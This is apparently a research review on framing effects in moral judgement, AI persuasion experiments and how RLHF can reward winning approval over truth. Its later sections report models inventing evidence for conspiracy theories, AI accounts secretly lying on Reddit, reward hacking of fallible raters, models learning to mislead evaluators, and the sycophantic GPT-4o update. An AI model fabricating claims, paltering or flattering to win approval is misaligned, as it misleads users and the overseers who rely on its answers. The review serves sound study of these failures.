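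False answers attributed to people can shift their opinions for at least a week. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people answer questions on a tablet that secretly moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected about half of the changes. A week later, their views on the same issues had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those the experimenter had asked to explain the answers than among those who had only confirmed them. The experimenter offered no arguments, so these people had persuaded themselves. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. In that experiment, people with better analytical skills corrected more of the changes, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

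But the name "choice blindness" may be misleading. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 64 people chose between pairs of photographs or faces and were sometimes shown the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Their pupils widened after a swap whether or not they mentioned it, and some later admitted noticing swaps they hadn't mentioned. People might stay silent to avoid embarrassing the experimenter, or because they assume the mistake was theirs.

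It's unclear how far this applies to moral statements, since a photograph is easier to recognise than a changed word. Even if a participant noticed the swap and defended the false answer out of politeness, they might still end up believing it. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment by Janis and King in which people who argued for a prediction as a role-play came to believe it more.

### Disgust, sympathy and the single victim

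The evidence that emotion changes moral judgements is weaker than its reputation suggests. Several well-known experiments reported that people condemned wrongdoing more harshly when they felt incidental disgust, which is disgust unrelated to the case, such as from a bad smell in the room. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. Results with pleasant smells are also hard to interpret. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study in which the smell of a cleaning product influenced philosophers about as much as it did other people, but in the opposite direction.

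The *identifiable-victim effect* is the tendency to give more help to one particular person than to many people known only as a number. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people give a charity some of the money they had earned in a study. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the experiment with about a thousand people online and found no such difference, so the original result is no longer strong evidence that focusing on one child increases donations.

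Emotional language has done slightly better. *It's not right but it's permitted*, a study of how the wording of questions affects moral judgement, reports that earlier work found that describing a dilemma in highly emotional language has a significant but subtle effect on how wrong people think an action is. This is a much smaller effect than emotion is popularly thought to have. On this evidence, choosing which outcomes to count or which case to present first would be a more effective way to change a moral verdict than releasing a smell in the room.

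### Professional legal judges

Unlike philosophers, legal judges routinely decide people's fates, and they are trained and professionally expected to set irrelevant matters aside. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave short written cases to 167 federal magistrate judges in the United States to test for five common errors of judgement, including framing effects. All five influenced the judges' decisions, though the judges seemed somewhat less susceptible to framing than laypeople.

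*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports a more realistic experiment with a more worrying result. Thirty-two US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent and details that made the defendant more or less sympathetic but had no legal bearing on the appeal. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The exact figure is uncertain because there were so few judges. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention what the defendant was like, so anyone who read only those reasons would have concluded that the law had decided the case.

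Judges in a courtroom also see things that a written case leaves out. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) divide what a judge can use to predict reoffending into recorded facts, case-specific information missing from the records, and noise. They count an expression of remorse as information and the defendant's demeanour as noise. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a judge has to infer remorse largely from demeanour.

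### Why a contradiction shows error without an answer key

These experiments look for contradictions, because nobody has a list of correct answers to moral dilemmas. A single verdict can't be proved wrong the way a counterexample refutes a conjecture, but a judge who can be persuaded to give opposite verdicts on the same case must be wrong at least once. Suppose a resident would vote to close the town's clinic if the proposal stated the money saved by closing it, but would vote against closing it if the same proposal stated the money lost by keeping it open. We can tell that one of those votes is a mistake without knowing which.

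This only works if the two descriptions present the same case. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, illustrates this with a trolley case told in a Scottish accent. Someone who judges it wrong to turn the trolley is committed to the same judgement when the speaker has a Scottish accent, because the accent has no bearing on what the bystander should do. The same goes for wording the case in terms of "save" or "kill", if the numbers are the same.

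If a question has a right answer, the size of a framing effect gives a minimum error rate. In the disease problem, 72% of one group and 22% of the other chose the first programme. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so at least 50% of people would have answered differently under the other description. Each of them is wrong under one of the two descriptions, so if both are equally common, at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. The argument applies less well to the disease problem itself, because both programmes save 200 people on average, and someone who considers them equally good can pick either without making a mistake. It is stronger when people say outright that an action is right or wrong.

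Demaree-Cotton accepts that contradictions reveal error but denies that there are enough of them to discredit moral intuition in general. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had argued that framing effects make our moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without supporting arguments. In reply, Demaree-Cotton collected results from experiments on moral judgement and subtracted the percentage of people giving a verdict under one frame from the percentage giving it under the other. If 88% give a verdict under one frame and 66% under the other, the frame decides the verdict for 22% of people, and the other 78% would have said the same thing either way. On average, about 80% of verdicts would have been the same under either frame. Demaree-Cotton adds that most of these experiments used strange dilemmas with no obvious answer, and that people's verdicts are probably harder to change on everyday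 questions they have strong opinions about.

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reply that the subtraction doesn't show how likely any one person is to change their verdict. They are right. Suppose 60% of people approve of an action under one description and 40% under another. It could be that 20% of people would change their verdict, or that everyone would, with 60% going from approval to disapproval and 40% going the other way. Demaree-Cotton's method assumes that nobody moves against the general trend, so 80% is the largest share of verdicts that could have stayed the same, not an estimate of the share that did. Measuring that share would take experiments that show both descriptions to the same person, and McDonald and colleagues found only 19 articles that did so.

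Even if the 80% figure is right, it describes the effect of one frame on one person. Several frames may act at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of deciding the verdict, only about half of all verdicts would be unaffected (0.8³ = 0.51). Demaree-Cotton raises this objection and says that nobody had studied how frames combine. A vote can also magnify a small shift. If each of the nine residents on the panel has a 40% chance of approving a bad plan, and they decide independently, a majority will approve it 27% of the time. An author who is free to choose the plan's description will presumably choose one that makes approval more likely. If that description raises each resident's chance to 60%, a majority will approve the plan 73% of the time.

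### When being moved is not a mistake

Some apparent framing effects may be reasonable responses to different information. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If they do, the first programme is better in the "saved" version than in the "die" version, and it makes sense to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Philosophers who know the disease problem presumably also know that the numbers are exact, yet they showed the effect as strongly as anyone. And when people met a second problem of this kind with the opposite wording, their answers stayed closer to their answers to the first, which a difference in meaning does not explain.

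In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people were more willing to call an act "wrong" than "blameworthy". These judgements are consistent, because a person can do wrong without deserving blame, for instance by accident.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich studied a dilemma in which a traveller can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53% said that a traveller named Jim was morally obliged to shoot, but only 19% said so when the traveller was "you". Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9% saying so for Jim and 36% for "you". Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect, since it should make no difference who the traveller is. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because readers know much more about themselves than about Jim. They know whether they could shoot straight and how the killing would affect them afterwards, and both could matter morally.

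Order effects can be defended in a similar way. Someone who has just condemned pushing a hiker in front of a boxcar has been reminded that saving five people doesn't excuse every way of killing one. It's not obviously irrational for them to then judge pulling the lever more critically. But if the comparison is a good reason to think worse of pulling the lever, people who rated it first still erred by being too lenient.

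Emotional appeals can also supply reasons. Suppose a woman tells the panel, in tears, that she needs dialysis three times a week and that the next clinic is two hours away. The residents had thought of the closure as a line in the budget, and several change their votes. They have learned a relevant fact about the plan. If a dry memo stating the same fact would also have changed their votes, the tears made no difference. If it wouldn't have, it is harder to say whether the tears misled them or the memo would have failed to convey how bad the journey is. If the two verdicts conflict, one of them is wrong, but the calmer one isn't necessarily right.

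## How well AI systems persuade people

People in the framing experiments read a few fixed sentences, but an AI system can write a new argument for each listener, answer objections within a second and keep going for as long as the listener does. Most large experiments on such conversations concern attitudes to policies. Others concern beliefs about facts, and a few smaller ones moral judgments.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

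*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

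AI systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 moved people about 13 points towards the side the AI was arguing for, compared with the control chat, and every group of human persuaders did worse.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
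| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual debater, or anyone else, did reliably better than the AI. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. If all nine residents on the panel started out against closing the clinic, and each independently had a 48% chance of being persuaded, a majority would approve the closure 45% of the time. If each had a 24% to 34% chance, a majority would approve it 4% to 16% of the time.

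In the fourth experiment, persuaders asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

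The researchers also tried to close the gap between people and AI. They invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written in their place. After about eight hours with it, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

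All of this took place in typed chats between strangers. The platform blocked pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so they may have been slower than they would be in an ordinary messaging app. Canvassers might also do better face to face.

### Many claims, delivered fast

The tie suggests that the AI is more persuasive because it says more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their views. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear remaining difference between AI and human persuaders.

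Slowing the AI also changed how much it said and how many claims it made, so we can't tell from that comparison which of the three mattered. But when the researchers compared the number of claims with the number of words, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. They offer several possible reasons. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Listeners might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, in which case padding would work as well as evidence. Listeners also have less chance to think of objections when 294 words arrive at once.

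An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a model more persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 people in the UK talk to 19 models about 707 political issues, and randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the plain instruction: recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, a long, sympathetic style of conversation. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

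The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, apparently because OpenAI had trained it differently after it learned to predict text. Its claims were accurate about 12.5 percentage points less often.

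In another test, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. For the open models they tried, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers had not asked for false claims, but the system chose replies only by their predicted persuasiveness and did not filter out inaccurate ones.

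The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded people no better. A false claim that persuades as well as a true one can still lead a human judge to accept a wrong answer. Participants in the 2026 experiments were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

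### Whether truth has an advantage

True conclusions usually have better evidence behind them, which might make them easier for an AI to argue for. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

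In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o produced shifts of 11.9 and 12.9 points. So people who started at about 55 ended near 68 or 43, depending on which side the researchers told the model to take. In one conversation, a participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99.

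The model supplied what looked like new evidence, and these participants had no quick way to find out that some of it was invented, so this isn't quite a framing effect. Even so, a judge in their position isn't sound. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. But across all four experiments, models that followed their instructions got better overall ratings when they argued against the theories.

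Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The difference was greater in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory lowered the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. Arguments for the theory raised the share who would post in its favour by at most 9 points, even with the models that raised belief most. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading something that might be false because it could damage their reputation.

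False beliefs were also easy to undo. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants who had heard arguments for a theory that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99 dropped to 10. But these corrections came immediately, from someone who knew which claims were false, and a judge who has just accepted a bad answer doesn't normally get that kind of correction.

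In the third experiment the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before, but arguments in favour raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. When it did support the theory, it was less persuasive than before.

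The instruction didn't remove the effect, because a model can mislead people with true statements. It can pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them, which Costello and colleagues call *paltering*. Checking each claim separately won't reveal this. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the conspiracy theories by about 11 points.

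The fourth experiment compared newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory anyway, and belief fell by 14 points. The participants who talked to GPT-5.2 were protected by its training, which a human judge can't control.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

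Experiments on moral verdicts began with the trolley problem. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against, depending on how the question was worded. People who read its advice tended to judge the case the way it advised. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards correctly identify the adviser and the advice, so the result describes attentive readers. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024), Ikeda found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, though decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change.

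Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used dilemmas that someone might plausibly ask a chatbot about. In one, a person has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. In their first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice before answering. Those advised to take the selfish option gave answers roughly 14 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those advised to take the generous one. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

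In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI adviser for help with other problems. The researchers had instructed the adviser to give half of them useless advice. For example, it answered a question about lazy teammates by suggesting daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. These people rated the adviser as much less trustworthy, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the other half.

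Following the advice could still be sensible, since a good reason is good whoever gives it, so the third experiment varied the reasons. All 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option, with sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish, and adding sensible reasons made no detectable difference. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points in the other direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow the advice unless something about it looks obviously wrong. Krügel and colleagues found a similar result with a trolley-style dilemma in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025).

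People may have been responding reasonably. Most people can see for themselves why someone might want an extra $100, so the sensible reasons may have added nothing new. They also had good reason to give some weight to the bare recommendation, since it came from an adviser that had answered their earlier questions well. It would be more worrying if people also followed a bare recommendation from the adviser that had suggested interpretive dance, but the experiments didn't test that combination.

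*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 participants in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (based on duties and rules rather than consequences).

AI persuasion may have lasting effects. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale of immorality. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts a participant had rated above 5 and for strictness about acts rated below 5. On average, the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both shifts remained two weeks later.

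The sample is small, and the design makes the result hard to interpret. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people rate something twice. The comparison scenarios, which participants discussed with a neutral chatbot, had an average rating of about 5.5, so drift from the two ends of the scale could cancel out and leave the average unchanged. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a better test would randomise the direction of the argument.

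There is much less evidence on how AI systems affect people's moral verdicts than on how they affect attitudes to policy. Persuasion may also work differently in the two cases, since attitudes to policy shifted more when people heard more claims, while a single recommendation was enough to change answers to everyday dilemmas.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to read an argument or talk to a chatbot about a topic the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks to get used to it, then for eight more. For some participants, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,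 but only when the topic came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the stealth persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

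Part of the explanation is that the topic rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations with the stealth group, and 40% of that group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Allowing for people who never received a persuasive message roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The remaining gap is probably because the chatbot said so little about basic income. The sentences that named it came to about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey.

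Participants in the stealth group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. The open conversation shifted people's views ten times as much as the stealth one, even though they rated it a far more obvious attempt to persuade them.

Others had already argued that laboratory results overstate AI's influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks it is harder to get someone's attention than to be persuasive. Linch (2026), in an essay on AI persuasion for the research organisation Forethought, points out that the donors in the canvassing experiment gave away fractions of a pound. Linch guesses that AI's overall ability to influence people is between a typical person's and a typical professional's, partly because its visible effects on the world seem too small for it to be higher.

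Linch also describes contrary evidence. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments as better than about 78% of those by users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, the accounts changed more minds than about 98% of users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Visitors to that forum have already chosen to read arguments against their views, so getting their attention was not an obstacle.

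### Why a paid evaluator is closer to the laboratory

None of these experiments studied people whose job is to judge AI answers, so what follows is an inference. In ordinary life, the main obstacle to persuasion is that people don't have to read the argument. A paid evaluator has to read enough of it to reach a verdict, and gives that verdict straight away. If the developer records the verdict after ten minutes, it doesn't matter that the effect fades over ten months. In these respects the evaluator is more like a participant in the open conversation than one in the stealth group.

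The evaluator's task differs from the laboratory task in other ways. In RLHF, people usually compare finished answers rather than hold a long conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but the message alone still shifted people's opinions by about 7 points. Evaluators may also be told to look for errors and have time to check claims. They use AI often, and Costello and colleagues found frequent users harder to persuade. Evaluators who expect someone to review their verdicts may be as careful as people were about what they posted publicly.

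People may be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI, as evaluators do. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. This may not apply to an evaluator who reads a single answer and cannot reply. It could matter more when evaluators question a model before deciding, and an opponent who raises objections for them might help.

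A shift of 7 points on a 100-point scale matters most when two answers seem about equally good, because a small shift then determines which one people choose. It won't make most people accept an answer they consider terrible. Over thousands of close comparisons, random mistakes tend to cancel out, but a consistent preference for answers with more claims does not, and a model trained on those comparisons can learn to make more claims.

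## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

The persuasion experiments measured how much one conversation changed one listener's views. Training gives a model many attempts and reinforces the ones that win approval, so a judge's occasional mistakes matter much more.

Suppose a panel accepts a bad plan 5% of the time, and the plan's author can keep rewriting the presentation until one version passes. If each version has an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one of n versions passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is about 51% for 14 versions and 95% for 60, even if the author knows nothing about the panel's weaknesses.

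Repeated tries also make acceptance less informative. Suppose half of all plans are good, and the panel accepts 90% of the good ones on a single try. If bad plans get one try too, 45% of all plans are good and accepted while 2.5% are bad and accepted, so 94.7% of accepted plans are good. That share falls quickly as bad plans get more tries:

| Tries for each bad plan | Chance that one try passes | Share of accepted plans that are good |
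|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 94.7% |
| 14 | 51% | 64% |
| 60 | 95% | 49% |

Giving good plans 14 tries as well only raises the 64% to 66%, because the panel was already accepting most of them. A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, however many tries are made. Even with an interactive proof that has a one-in-eight-million chance of error, a dishonest prover would need nearly six million independent tries for an even chance of success.

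Real verdicts are not independent. If the panel's mistakes depend only on the plan, not its presentation, the same 5% of bad plans pass every time and rewriting doesn't help any others pass. In a mixed case, half of bad plans might have no chance of passing while the other half have a 10% chance per version. The error rate on a single try is still 5%, but 39% of bad plans pass within 14 tries, and the share can never exceed half.

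Correlation can also help the author. If a story about a dying teacher wins the panel over to one bad plan, it will probably work for the next one too, so the author only has to find it once. A model in training has the same advantage, because what it learns from winning approval on one question carries over to others.

### Selection without intent

This can happen without anyone wanting to deceive the judge. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain an invented statistic, and raters approve 60% of those answers but 50% of the rest. The developer trains the next version to imitate the approved answers, then repeats the process. Each round multiplies the odds that an answer contains an invented statistic by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After ten rounds, about 41% of answers contain one, and after twenty, about 81% do.

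The raters rewarded fabrication without deciding to, because they failed to notice it slightly too often. The model can learn to fabricate from this without any theory of what raters are like. If the raters had slightly preferred answers without invented statistics, the same training process would have removed the fabrication.

*Reward hacking* means raising the score that training rewards without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure. *Judge hacking* is reward hacking that exploits a judge's systematic errors, as with the invented statistics.

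### When the score rises and quality falls

In RLHF the model is usually optimised against a reward model, which adds its own errors to those of the people it learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they replaced people with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

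As the small reward model's score kept rising, the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called *over-optimisation*. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and returns to its starting value at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still held with up to 60,000.

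Random errors in the score would not by themselves explain the fall. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in score is then a real gain in quality, so quality keeps rising with the score. For quality to fall, the errors must be more lopsided than this, for instance because some terrible answers get extremely high scores.

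Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall, but the benefit of more data grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain through data alone would require raising that number to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 to 10¹⁶. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, closely matched this relationship. They also concluded that developers should let a model's drift from its starting point, measured as d², grow only about in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

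Both sets of experiments treat the gold model as correct by definition. Real raters make mistakes, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce every one of them.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to test whether RLHF makes models better at fooling people, and not just reward models. In the first, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the code.

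The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without telling evaluators which version they were seeing. The models became barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers more often. On questions that both versions got wrong, false acceptance rose sharply:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
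| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on its programs than on the earlier version's. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its programs were harder to read. Some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier version's typically failed the first.

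These results are now much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training process had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but no part of the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model lacked the text needed to check its answers, so training could reward almost nothing except sounding convincing. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

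Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the general reward model, which also meant switching to a newer language model that could read whole stories. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they again withheld the information missing from the original setup but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as it had originally. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, so we can't tell from this work how convincing the remaining wrong answers would have been.

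Wen and colleagues said they deliberately limited the evaluators' information because real evaluators can't check everything either. That setting is reasonable to study, but the results best support the claim that training favours persuasion when the reward cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, which is much narrower than the claim that standard RLHF misleads people. Their control experiment also supports the narrower claim. When they rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

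Later work with other tasks fits this narrower claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an assistant's claims about a feature with the information in its instructions. RLHF increased unjustified positive claims, and the increase was larger when the instructions gave no information than when they gave a negative answer. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), models learned to invent specific details when trained against one reward model and to deflect questions when trained against another. Neither reward model could verify what it rewarded.

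### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Raters may reward a mistake because they like it, not just because they fail to notice it. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of truth or good advice. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because of sycophancy.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse.

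OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Standard evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

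An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Flattery went against OpenAI's own specification for its models, which has a whole section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's account is the company's own early assessment, and it did not isolate how much of the change came from the ratings.

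Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested the mechanism more directly. For each factual question in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling chose agreeing replies more often as n grew, which made the model less truthful. On the rest, where corrections scored higher, it chose agreeing replies less often and the model became more truthful.

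Shapira and colleagues would regard a proof checker that scored falsehoods above truths as wrongly specified, but a reward model that does so may accurately reflect people's preferences. They suspect the bias toward falsehoods is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. If they are right, having someone else rate the answers would help, but they haven't tested this.

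However, most sycophancy may not come from RLHF. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, on three benchmarks. Most of it was already present after the models had learned to predict text and imitate example answers. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

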